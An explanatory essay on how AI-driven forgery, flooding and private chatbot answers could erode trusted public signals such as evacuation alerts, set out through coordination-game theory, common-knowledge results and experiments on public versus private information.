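# Loss of trusted shared signals as a path to failures of coordination

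## What are shared signals, and how could losing them cause a disaster?

A shared signal is a message or number that many people observe and use to coordinate their actions. Official statements, emergency alerts, prices and published statistics are examples. Some writers on AI risk fear that AI will make these signals so easy to fake, deny or bypass that institutions can no longer act together. They fear this would be catastrophic in an emergency that only joint action could contain.

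Evacuation orders are a familiar example of a shared signal. In 2017, they affected more than eight million people in the United States. A local government that orders people out of an area must also manage the traffic, choose the routes and find the shelters, according to guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), *Planning Considerations* (2019). In a Los Angeles County wildfire, the fire service typically decides which area has to empty, and law enforcement carries out the evacuation. Residents have to leave, drivers have to keep to the safe routes, and staff have to be at the shelters. The order is little use to any of them unless the others act on it too.

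Coordination broke down during the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles on 7 January 2025. The Los Angeles Police Department's *2025 Palisades Fire After-Action Report* (2025) starts its chronology with an emergency call at 10:23 in the morning. By 11:30 one queue of cars north of Sunset Boulevard, a main road out, was almost a mile long. Soon after one o'clock, with fire on both sides of the road, officers told drivers to leave their cars and flee on foot. The empty cars then blocked fire engines, and firefighters had to clear them with a bulldozer. Police at the first command post described coordination with the fire department as minimal. Many of the 160-odd calls for help were about people who had already got out, because mobile networks were down or overloaded and relatives could not check. A separate review for Los Angeles County (2025) found that county policy did not make clear who issues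 evacuation orders. Coordination can fail even when people believe the signal, and neither review cites AI or distrust of the evacuation order as a cause here.

### A game for two

Game theorists call a situation a coordination game when each person's best action depends on others choosing the matching action. New Orleans has put up seventeen 14-foot statues as pick-up points for residents who cannot evacuate on their own. A resident and a bus driver who cannot call each other as a hurricane approaches face a coordination game at one of these statues. Each can go to the statue or stay put. If both go, each gains 1. Whoever goes alone loses 2, because the resident waits outdoors as the storm comes in, or the driver takes a bus into a flooding city for nobody. Whoever stays put gains 0, whatever the other does.

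| Payoffs (resident, driver) | Driver goes | Driver stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Resident goes | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Resident stays put | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

This game has two stable outcomes, one where both people go and one where both stay put, because in either case neither gains by switching alone. Both would prefer the outcome in which they meet, but that preference isn't enough to bring it about. Say the resident thinks the driver will come with probability q. Going is then worth q − 2(1 − q), or 3q − 2, which is above zero only when q is more than two thirds. Even though the resident has no doubt about the hurricane, doubt about the driver is enough to keep her at home, and the driver is making the same calculation about her.

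Real evacuations fit the model only loosely. A family with a car may do best to leave regardless of what the neighbours do, and if the roads are crowded, it may even prefer that they stay. The need to match is strongest between passengers and buses, evacuees and shelters, or fire engines and the police who clear the road for them. But households do watch each other. *Evacuate or Stay?*, a paper on typhoon evacuation in China, draws on earlier research in which the departure of friends and relatives strongly encouraged people to leave too.

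### Knowing that others know

A true and believable warning helps raise the resident's confidence in the driver, but how the warning arrives also matters a good deal. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, even if nobody knows that the others do. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class of students who all arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says it out loud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know.

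Suppose the city texts the resident and the driver separately, and neither learns of the other's message. The order is mutual knowledge because both know it, but each still has to guess whether the other does. If a loudspeaker reads out the same order where each can see the other listening, they have much less to guess. The loudspeaker has publicity, meaning that people can see others receiving the signal. Publicity is separate from whether the signal is true. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) used this property to explain mass ceremonies, and also why sellers of "social" goods tend to buy advertising on popular and expensive television shows. Even a very noticeable event can lack publicity. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of neighbours who each watch an act of vandalism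 through a gap in the curtains, without knowing that the others have seen it.

The effect on behaviour can be large. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Kyle Thomas and Steven Pinker and two colleagues paired people online as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a smaller, certain profit or try for a larger joint profit by making hot dogs and buns to match. About 15% of players tried to cooperate when they knew that conditions favoured joint work but not what their partner knew. About 50% did when the players had some knowledge of what each other knew, and about 85% did when a loudspeaker announced the conditions to both. An online market game is very different from a hurricane, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to behaviour in a disaster, but the increase is what we would expect from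 the game above.

Nobody can hold an endless chain of "she knows that he knows" in mind, and people seem to take a shortcut instead. When De Freitas and colleagues described two characters who had witnessed an event together, participants were on average 76% confident in beliefs about beliefs two levels deep, and still 73% confident at six levels. The shortcut also leads to errors. When one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, 23% of participants' judgments wrongly allowed beliefs of any depth.

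### Three ways for a signal to fail

A signal can be false. During the January 2025 fires, thousands of residents across the Los Angeles region received warning messages by accident, the San Fernando Valley Sun reported. If everyone believes a false signal, they may still coordinate very well, but on the wrong thing.

People can also disbelieve a true signal. According to FEMA's guidance, people are most likely to heed an evacuation order from an authority or local source that they trust. Without that trust, the resident stays at home even if the forecast is accurate, while the driver waits at the statue.

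People can also believe the signal without being sure that others believe it. Suppose the resident and the driver both accept the order completely, but each sees only a 60% chance that the other accepts it. Anyone who rejects it is sure to stay home. Going is then worth 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2, so both stay home. At 70%, it is worth 0.7 − 0.6, or +0.1, and going becomes worthwhile. A pollster who asked them whether they trusted the order would find complete trust in both cases, so the failure is hard to spot from outside, and people may not discover it until they need each other.

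### From a weakened signal to a disaster

The threat model, meaning the sequence of events by which the harm would come about, has four links:

1. AI degrades one or more shared signals.
2. People stop acting on them.
3. Institutions that depend on those signals cannot act jointly.
4. A shock arrives, such as a hurricane, a banking panic or an epidemic, and does harm that joint action would have prevented.

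The disaster follows only if every link holds, and each could fail for ordinary reasons. People who lose faith in one source often have a substitute signal, another source they can use for the same decision. A resident who distrusts the alert on her phone can smell the smoke. Substitutes help less when people need to act alike, because neighbours who turn to different sources may do different things. Institutions also have private channels, so a police chief can telephone a fire chief without a public alert. But private channels fail too. In the Palisades, the utility shut down a radio repeater site because of the wind and fire, and commanders sometimes had to reach officers through a supervisor who had their personal mobile numbers.

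A disaster can come long after people stop trusting a shared signal. A city whose residents would no longer obey an evacuation order may function normally for years, until there is a fire. The absence of disasters is therefore weak evidence that shared signals still work, though it isn't evidence that they are failing.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines catastrophic harms as those that affect about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but still allow recovery. The Palisades Fire, by comparison, killed 12 people and forced more than 60,000 from their homes. For failed signals to cause a catastrophe by this definition, either many would have to fail together or a few would have to fail in a place where much of the world depends on them.

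AI could start the chain by at least five routes:

- Forging: someone uses AI to produce a false alert, a false statistic or a deepfake, which is a realistic image, video or voice recording that AI has made or altered.
- Flooding: AI turns out so many plausible messages that people cannot pick out the genuine one, or cannot tell which one others have picked.
- Giving liars cover: once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a person can dismiss true evidence as fake, and the gain from doing so is the liar's dividend.
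- Faulty checking: people ask an AI tool whether a message is genuine, and the tool passes a fake or rejects a real warning.
- Private answers: people put their questions to a chatbot instead of consulting a public source, so each may learn the truth without seeing what anyone else has learned.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) collects incidents from 2023 to 2025. In one, a Hong Kong fraud, an employee authorised large transfers after a video meeting with apparent senior colleagues, which criminals had fabricated from public video and voice material. The fraud targeted one employee rather than a shared signal, but a forger of official statements could use the same technique. Ferrara reports that detection of AI-made material remains imperfect, especially after a file is compressed or re-encoded. Ferrara also describes propagandists who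 tailor different messages to small groups, so communities may not see the same claims and a rebuttal may miss the people it is for. The route through private answers needs no propagandist, and publicity disappears even if every answer is accurate and every user believes it.

Ferrara chose the incidents to illustrate a range of mechanisms, and they are far more relevant to the first link in the chain than to the last two.

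### Where the idea comes from, and how it differs from a fear of persuasion

Most of the ideas behind this risk are old. David Hume argued in 1740 that mutually beneficial conventions would disappear if people did not know what behaviour to expect from one another. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling considered how a couple who lose each other in a department store manage to meet again, and in 1969 the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge. Political scientists and security researchers later asked whether an enemy could attack common knowledge. *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (Farrell and Schneier, 2018) treats a whole country as an information system that attackers can disrupt. Ferrara writes about epistemic security, roughly the protection of a society's means of finding out what is true. Surveys of AI risk also discuss the problem. Grey and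 Segerie list "epistemic erosion" among the risks that arise as AI spreads through society without any one system misbehaving, and they warn that sustained disinformation could make collective decisions impossible.

The more common worry about AI and information is that AI will persuade many people of falsehoods. Henry Farrell's essay *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* argues that disinformation is a smaller problem with social media than the damage to democratic publics. Farrell asks readers to treat the argument with suitable scepticism, since it rests on a personal reading of social theory and a partial understanding of current events.

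The game shows why the distinction is worth keeping. If someone convinces the resident and the driver that a hurricane is coming when none is, they will still meet at the statue as planned and lose only an afternoon. If the hurricane is real and both know it, but each doubts that the other will turn up, both will stay at home. Neither has a false belief about the weather, and each is even right about the other, because doubt keeps them both at home.

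The two problems overlap. A forged alert misleads people today and gives them a reason to ignore a real one next month. Ferrara describes two ways a society might go wrong, credulity and cynicism, and a cynical public can lose the ability to coordinate even if no one has convinced it of a particular falsehood.

False beliefs and the loss of a shared signal require different remedies and different measurements. A fact-checker who writes privately to every household can correct what each one believes about a storm, yet leave them all unsure what their neighbours believe or will do. A researcher can find out whether people have been misled by asking what they believe. To find out whether they could still act together, the researcher also has to ask what they think everyone else believes and what they expect everyone else to do.

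## How much shared knowledge does coordination need?

If coordination depends on what people think others believe, it matters how many layers of belief it requires. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If people needed all of this before they could act together, the smallest doubt about a public signal would stop them, and AI could cause a lot of harm by damaging such signals only slightly. Computer scientists and economists have proved results that seem to show coordination is this fragile. But another result from the same few years suggests that people can coordinate despite some doubt, and so does most of the behavior seen in experiments.

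### Two generals on two hills

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops overlooking an enemy in the valley. If both divisions attack at once they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured.

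Suppose General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived, and so on. In Halpern and Moses's version of the story (*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, 1990), the generals still cannot attack even though the messenger gets through every time, all night.

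Halpern and Moses proved that a correct protocol, meaning a set of rules under which neither general ever attacks alone, allows an attack only when the attack is common knowledge. A general can act only on what he has seen, so if A attacks, he would also attack in every other situation that looks the same to him. Because the protocol is correct, B attacks in all of those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking. The same reasoning applies to B, so whenever both attack, both know it. Both generals can work this out from the rules, so each also knows that the other knows, and the argument can be repeated without limit, which makes the attack common knowledge.

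They also proved that unreliable messages can never create this common knowledge. The proof works backwards from the last message that arrived, whose sender can't tell whether it did. When a fact is common knowledge, everyone who shares it knows that it is, so common knowledge can't depend on a difference that one of them can't see. The last message therefore made no difference to whether the generals had common knowledge. The same argument applies to each earlier message, until none are left. With no messages, the generals don't attack, so they can't have common knowledge of an attack. It follows that they can't have it however many messages arrive, and the only correct protocol is one under which nobody ever attacks.

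Reliable messengers don't fully solve the problem. If every message is sure to arrive but its delivery time is slightly uncertain, each extra level of "she knows that he knows" requires a little more waiting, and the chain never finishes. Halpern and Moses point out that even people in the same room don't strictly have common knowledge of an announcement, because they don't all take it in at exactly the same instant.

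They ask whether this is a paradox, since people and computers coordinate all the time. They answer that full common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action, which few real tasks require. It is often enough for everyone to act within a short interval, or for the other side to act with high probability. They mention that a protocol of the high-probability kind exists, but leave the details to the reader. For example, General A could send ten messengers and attack regardless, while B attacks if any of them arrives. If each messenger independently has an even chance of getting through, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024.

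### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, which makes their failure less surprising. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed a version of the problem in which the players only weigh gains against losses, and found that they still fail to coordinate.

The New Orleans payoffs can illustrate this. When a hurricane is coming, each person gets 1 if both go to the statue, −2 for going alone and 0 for staying put. On a calm day the trip is a waste even if both make it, and calm days are at least as likely as hurricanes. Only the driver learns from the city whether a hurricane is coming. If one is, his computer automatically emails the resident, her computer confirms, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

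A resident who has received no email stays at home, because the day is almost certainly calm. Even if hurricanes were as common as calm days, the chance that one is coming and the first email went missing would be just under 1%.

Now take a driver who knows that a hurricane is coming, has sent the first email and has had no reply. Either his email went missing, which had a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and her confirmation went missing, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. Given that one of these happened, the probability that his email never arrived is

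0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099) = 1/1.99, or about 50.3%.

If it never arrived, she is at home. Even if she is certain to go when it does arrive, going is worth at most 0.497 − 2 × 0.503 to him, or about −0.51, so he doesn't go.

Now take a resident who received that first email, confirmed it and heard nothing more. The probability that her confirmation went missing is again 1/1.99, and if it did, the driver is in the situation described in the last paragraph and stays at home. So she stays at home too. It follows that a driver who has sent two emails also stays at home, then a resident who has sent two, and so on for any number. Both people therefore stay at home even though an exchange runs to a hundred emails on average before one goes missing.

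A more reliable network wouldn't help. If only one email in a million went missing, the probability would be 1/1.999999, still just over a half. With these payoffs, each needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will go.

Oddly, the confirmations keep the driver and the resident from meeting at the statue, even after a hundred emails. They can meet if the driver's computer sends just one email and the resident can't reply. The driver is then 99% sure that she has it. If she goes whenever she gets the email, going is worth 0.99 − 0.02, or 0.97, to him, and once she has the email she can count on him to go.

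### Common p-belief

An idea in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, by the game theorists Monderer and Samet (1989), explains this. Here, people count as confident of something if they give it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief when everyone is confident of it, everyone is confident that everyone is confident of it, and so on without end. Unlike common knowledge, this doesn't require anyone to be certain. When p is close to 1, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge, according to a summary of this work in *Beyond unison*, a paper on people making music together.

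For the resident and the driver, p must be at least 2/3. If a siren sounds only when a hurricane is coming, and each of them independently has a 90% chance of hearing it, then whenever both hear it, each is 90% sure that both did. Each is therefore also 90% sure that both are 90% sure, and this reasoning can be repeated indefinitely. If each plans to go after hearing the siren, going has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7.

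When both people hear the siren, neither knows that the other heard it. They have only the first level of the generals' chain of knowledge, yet they do better than a couple who have exchanged fifty emails, because their doubt is only 10% at every level. The emails give many levels of certainty, followed by a level where the doubt is slightly over 50%. If exactly ten emails have arrived, the sender of the tenth has had no reply and thinks it slightly more likely that only nine arrived. Whoever sent the last email has the same doubt however many arrive, so the hurricane never becomes common 2/3-belief. Rubinstein's result and the p-belief result are therefore compatible. "Almost common knowledge" can mean many levels of knowledge or a high probability at every level, and only the second helps here. Morris (1999) showed more generally that replacing "knows" with "believes with probability p"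 produces very different notions, depending on which definition of common knowledge one starts from.

The 2/3 comes from the payoffs. If meeting gains G and going alone loses L, the required p is L/(L + G). With a gain of 1, a loss of 4 raises it to 80% and a loss of 9 raises it to 90%. Reaching the required p makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it. Both people staying at home remains a stable outcome however loud the siren is, because neither would want to go alone.

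Most official signals are more like the siren than the emails. A city that broadcasts an evacuation order doesn't wait for every household to acknowledge it. People also know much of what they need to know about each other beforehand. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers. They also note that the problem disappears for computers that share a single memory and rely on its contents, since those contents are common knowledge among them. A published statistic that everyone looks up in the same place works in a similar way.

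The email game is a better model for two organisations that have lost their common channel and have to reach each other by private messages, as police commanders sometimes did in the Palisades. But the game assumes that people will reason through any number of steps of doubt about what the other side knows, which real commanders are unlikely to do as a fire approaches.

### Why it helps to hear the news together

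Halpern and Moses discuss a puzzle in which a public announcement lets people learn something new, even though each of them already knows the announced fact. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. Alice has reasoned that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded from the announcement that he was muddy, and said yes the first time. Bob has reasoned the same way.

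If the father had instead told each child the same thing in secret, neither would ever have worked it out. Alice could not have inferred anything from Bob's first "no", because she wouldn't have known that he had been told too. The task requires only as many levels of the endless chain as there are muddy children, so ten muddy children need ten levels. A public announcement supplies enough levels for any number of children.

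Chwe applied the same reasoning to public rituals, arguing that explanations of a ceremony should consider how it generates common knowledge, as well as its meaning or content, which people usually focus on. The crowd at a coronation may learn nothing new about who the king is, but everyone learns that everyone else has seen him crowned. Someone thinking of disobeying him now has a better idea of what the neighbours will expect. Chwe also used the argument to explain why it helps a group to talk in an inward-facing circle, where each person can see that the others are paying attention.

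### What people do in experiments

Rubinstein's analysis was theoretical, and hardly anyone behaves like the players in it. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested 802 people on a game with a similar structure. Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They should meet for coffee in the canteen if both arrive before nine, and otherwise go to their offices. The worst outcome is for them to end up in different places. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to allow for a colleague who arrives at nine and goes to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to allow for a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and may go to the office for that reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival, so the only plan that never separates the two is for both always to go to the office.

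Players didn't do this. Those who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen about 90% of the time, and those who arrived at 8:50 chose it about half the time. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86% of the time, but when one arrived at 8:50, they split up almost half the time. Of the 340 pairs who played online, only 46 finished all ten rounds with any bonus left. The average bonus was $2.36, whereas always going to the office would have earned $9.80. Players didn't improve much with practice.

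In follow-up questions, fewer than 4% of players gave the correct answer that no arrival time makes the canteen completely safe. Asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both colleagues had time for coffee, although Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that many may have understood the phrase in its everyday sense. This suggests people treat two or three levels of the chain as if they were the whole chain. In ordinary life this mistake is mostly useful because it lets people coordinate, but it also means they may feel sure of each other until coordination fails.

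People do respond strongly when an experimenter makes it obvious that information is public. The butcher-and-baker game, from Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues' *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can each catch something small alone or bring down a large animal together. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, the research included four experiments with 1,033 people.

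In the private condition, a messenger told a player that working together would pay, and the player learned nothing about what the partner knew. In one secondhand condition, the player also learned that the partner knew. In the other, the player learned that the partner knew that the player knew. In the public condition, a loudspeaker announced the news. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a report of a talk by Pinker, reports that about 10% of players tried to work together after a private message and about 90% after the loudspeaker announcement, slightly further apart than the 15% and 85% that Thomas reported. It puts both secondhand conditions at just under half, so one more level of "he knows that I know" seems to have added little, while making the news public added a great deal.

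Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that cooperation after a private message stayed at around 15% even when the team varied the payouts or the number of people. This fits badly with the theory, because players working out a threshold like L/(L + G) should have cooperated more often when the rewards were larger. Perhaps people sort situations into "public" and "not public" and don't calculate much beyond that. The experimenters also told players exactly what their partners knew. Bolander and colleagues object that people outside the laboratory have to work this out for themselves, and their own players did it badly.

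De Freitas and colleagues studied how well people judge what others know. In their first study, 60 people read stories in which two characters witnessed an event together, one learned of it without the other's knowledge, or each secretly knew that the other knew. When the characters had witnessed the event together, participants were 88% confident that a character knew of it, only about 12 points more than for a belief two levels deep. Participants also saw an unreadable sentence with 18 layers of knowing, and 63% agreed that a character who had jointly witnessed the event would be justified in believing it.

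The second study replaced the stories with a cartoon, which 57 people watched. Two security guards in a library see a student spill coffee. When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5% of participants accepted the 18-layer belief. When each guard saw the spill from a separate aisle, unaware of the other, 17.5% accepted it, although it wasn't justified. In other versions, the guards spied on each other through gaps in the shelves, or discovered from security footage that the other had seen them watching. Here too, some participants treated a few levels of knowledge as unlimited. The mistake is easy to make, and De Freitas and colleagues admit in a footnote that two of them made it while designing the study and the third caught it.

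Both samples were small, and participants had nothing of their own at stake because they were judging fictional characters. So the study is good evidence that people distinguish public events from private ones, but it doesn't show that they would take risks based on that distinction.

### A soap opera in a Mexican village

In a 2013 field experiment, described in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2018), Arias worked with UNESCO to test whether a 57-minute audio soap opera could change norms about violence against women in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca. Such a norm is partly a coordination problem, because a person who speaks up against a violent neighbour risks less if others will do the same.

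The village loudspeaker broadcast the programme, but steep slopes block the sound from part of the village. There, randomly chosen households received the programme on a CD and listened at home, and the research team was careful not to let them know that anyone else had it. Where the loudspeaker could be heard, randomly chosen households were invited to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

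People in households invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than those in CD households to say that they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife, and 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. They also believed more strongly that the community saw the violence as a serious problem. The CD had no detectable effect compared with hearing nothing. The script included lines about what the citizens of Quialana believed, so people with the CD had heard a claim about their neighbours' views, but they had no sign that their neighbours had heard it too.

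Even without an invitation, the loudspeaker also changed what people thought their neighbours would accept, though the evidence that it changed their own intentions was weaker. An unintended effect was that people who received the broadcast publicly became more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, so a public signal can also coordinate expectations around bad news. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have made people more aware of how common the violence already was.

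The study covered one broadcast in one village. Terrain determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so the two areas may have differed in ways that Arias didn't measure, although the measured household characteristics were similar. Only about one in four invited households went to the cafeteria. Some people may have told interviewers what they thought their neighbours now wanted to hear, though that would also be a sign that the norm had changed. A small null result for the CD can't show that private persuasion never works, but the study does suggest that publicity helps outside games with butchers and bakers too.

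### How much doubt coordination can take

The p-belief result is partly reassuring for the threat model because a shared signal doesn't have to be beyond doubt. With the New Orleans payoffs, the resident and the driver can each accept up to a one-in-three chance that the other won't come, so a few forged alerts a year might change nothing if most people still expected each other to act. Rubinstein's result, which would make every signal too fragile to rely on, applies less in practice because institutions mostly broadcast and people stop after two or three levels of reasoning about what others know.

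The margin is smaller when acting alone does more harm to the party that acts, and when more parties have to act. Suppose an evacuation works only if four other agencies all do their part, and each is 90% likely to, independently of the rest. The chance that all four do is about 66%, just under the two-thirds that the fifth agency needs if its payoffs are the same. The plan can therefore fail even if none of the five distrusts the order very much. A signal that all of them can see the others receiving helps because it makes them likely to act together or not at all, so their small doubts no longer multiply.

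AI could therefore weaken coordination by making people doubt a signal, as forgery and noise do, or by making the signal less public, as accurate answers from a private chatbot might.

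## What happens when a public signal becomes noisier or cheaper to fake?

The driver and the resident could rely on their siren because it sounded only when a hurricane was coming. Suppose forgers now send text alerts that look exactly like the city's, so that 30% of the alerts people receive are fake. Each person still has good reason to think the other has received the same alert. But because the alert may be fake, each must be much more confident that the other will act on it before doing so themselves.

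### When three alerts in ten are fake

A trip to the statue now pays off only if the alert is real and the other person also goes, in which case each gains 1. Assume for now that any other trip costs 2, whether the alert was fake or the other person stayed at home. Going is then worthwhile only if the chance of a successful trip is more than two-thirds. If the other person goes with probability q, and is as likely to go after a fake alert as after a real one, the condition is

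0.7 × q > 2/3, or q > 0.952.

Someone who is 70% sure that an alert is real must also be about 95% sure that the other person will act on it, up from 67% when every alert was real. In terms of common p-belief, forgery has raised the p that the two people need.

If the other person is 90% likely to go, as with the siren, the chance of a successful trip is now 0.63. Going was worth 0.7 before but is now worth 0.63 − 2 × 0.37, or −0.11, so both stay at home.

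When more alerts are fake, a few people who have given up on them can cause everyone else to stay at home. Suppose 6% of residents and drivers ignore all alerts, and the rest know this. When alerts were reliable, the other 94% could still go, because a 94% chance of meeting someone was far more than they needed. When 30% of alerts are fake, that chance is slightly too low, so they stay at home too. If more than a third of alerts are fake, going isn't worthwhile even if a partner is certain to come.

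The 95% figure depends on how much people lose by responding to a false alarm. If a trip after a fake alert wastes only an afternoon, a loss of 0.5, each person needs to be only about 74% sure that the other will respond. The figure also assumes that people respond equally to real and fake alerts. A driver who can often spot a fake might act on 96% of real alerts and 20% of fake ones. He then acts on only 73% of all alerts, but the resident can still rely on him when the alert is real. Forgers could instead raise the response to fake alerts by making them more frightening than the city's.

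People can tolerate even less forgery when they stand to lose more. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, Morris and Shin (2002) recount how the economist Larry Summers asked an audience to imagine that they had all lent him money. Each $10 earns $1 if he stays solvent and is lost if he goes bankrupt, while anyone who withdraws today breaks even. A lender should stay only if the chance of solvency is above 10/11, or about 91%. A one-in-ten chance that his accounts are forged and hide a bankruptcy would therefore be enough to make every lender withdraw, however much they trusted one another.

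### How much weight people give to a public signal

People usually have some private information as well as the official signal. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models how they combine the two when they want both to be right and to match one another.

Suppose households in a valley must decide when to leave before a flood. Each wants to leave at the right time, but also at about the same time as everyone else. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the weight a household puts on matching the others. Its best departure time is then (1 − r) times its estimate of the right time, plus r times its estimate of the average time at which others will leave. Everyone sees an official forecast with precision a, where precision is one divided by the variance of a signal's error. Each household also makes a private observation of the river, with precision b.

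A household that cared only about accuracy would give the forecast a weight of a/(a + b) and its own observation the rest. Morris and Shin showed that when households also want to match each other, the only equilibrium gives the forecast a weight of

a / (a + b(1 − r)).

If the two sources are equally precise, with a = b = 1, and r is 0.8, the forecast gets a weight of 1/1.2, or 0.83, compared with the 0.5 that its accuracy alone would justify.

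Households give the forecast extra weight because they want to leave when the others do. If all the others give it a weight of 0.5, a household guessing when they will leave knows the forecast they have seen but has to estimate their observations, and its best estimate of those gives the forecast half the weight. Its guess about the others therefore gives the forecast a weight of 0.75, and because it wants to match them, it raises the weight in its own decision to 0.7. If the others reason the same way, its best weight rises to 0.78, then 0.81, and eventually 0.83.

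If the forecast points to leaving at noon and a household's own observation points to four o'clock, a household that cared only about accuracy would leave at two. The household in the model leaves at 12:40. A forger who could shift the trusted forecast by six hours would shift everyone's departure by five hours, compared with three if they cared only about accuracy. Households in the model follow the forecast this closely because each is responding sensibly to what it expects the others to do, not because they are gullible.

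An error in the forecast also affects every household at once, while households' own mistakes about the river tend to cancel out. Morris and Shin considered a planner who cares only about the average decision. If 1,000 households each had private information as precise as the forecast, this planner would want them to give the forecast a weight of only about 0.1%. Morris and Shin call the example simplistic because it treats private errors as independent, and real households often share the same mistaken ideas.

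*Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (Morris and Shin, 2002) contains a version of the model that is closer to the problem of a fake alert, in which the public signal and each person's private signal are either right or wrong. Suppose both are right 70% of the time, r is again 0.8, and people choose how fully to prepare, from 0 to 100%. By Morris and Shin's formulas, a person whose own evidence supports the alert prepares to 73%, and a person whose evidence contradicts it still prepares to 66%. If people cared only about accuracy, the figures would be 84% and 50%. Someone who suspects that an alert is fake may therefore still act on it because others probably will.

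People can give a public signal even more weight if news of it spreads second-hand. *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* (Hüning and Meub, 2016) models a case in which some people see an announcement and act first, while the rest learn of it later from the media or from watching others. The first group gives the announcement extra weight because it expects the second group to follow.

Real people seem to overreact less than this. Cornand and Heinemann's *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (2015) draws on their laboratory experiment, in which paired subjects each received a private signal and a shared one of equal precision. Subjects gave the shared signal more weight as matching became more important, but less than the equilibrium formula predicts. They considered that their partners had also seen the shared signal, but mostly not that their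 partners would give it extra weight for the same reason. In the flood example, this would put the weight on the shared signal at about 0.7, so the forger would shift departures by about four hours. The experiment's results fit the earlier experiments in which people stopped after two or three levels of reasoning.

### When a better public signal does harm

In Morris and Shin's model, making a public signal more precise can leave people worse off on average. They measure welfare by how close people's actions are to the truth, because one person's gain from matching others well is another person's loss. The table uses their formulas with b = 1 and r = 0.8.

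| Precision of public signal | Weight people give it | Average squared error | Error if people cared only about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

With no public signal, people rely on their own observations and the error is 1. A poor public signal raises the error to 1.56, because people give it much more weight than its precision justifies in order to keep their actions close to each other's. They are better off than with no public signal only when its precision passes 0.6. Morris and Shin concluded that an official body whose audience is already well informed should publish more only if it can be very precise.

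Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model but argued that it supports publishing in almost every realistic case. A small improvement in the public signal does harm only if a/b is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). This expression peaks at one-eighth, when r is three-quarters, so a small improvement can hurt only if the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private information. Central banks put far more resources into studying the economy than any private forecaster does, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. Svensson also showed that a public signal as precise as private information is always better than none.

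The result is similar in the version of the model where each signal is either right or wrong. A more reliable public signal can then do harm only if each person's private signal is right at least 97% of the time, and few people could judge an approaching hurricane that accurately by looking out their window.

In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that a public signal can still need high precision to be better than none. Its precision must be above b(2r − 1), where b is the precision of private information. If r is 0.95, the public signal must be more than 90% as precise as private information. They also gave an example in which the official body and the public share the same mistaken conventional wisdom. The official body can then do better by leaving out the source that contains the mistake, even though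 this makes its announcement less precise. Svensson objected that with a more sensible value for the strength of the shared mistake, publishing the best estimate helps in this example too.

The case against a public signal is weaker for evacuations than in any of these calculations. When a bus and its passengers meet, nobody else loses, so the meeting has a value that Morris and Shin's measure leaves out. Hüning and Meub cite the economist Michael Woodford's result that the harmful effect disappears if coordination is valuable in itself. Cornand and Heinemann calculated that if people reason only to the limited extent seen in their laboratory experiments, a more precise public signal improves welfare even by Morris and Shin's measure.

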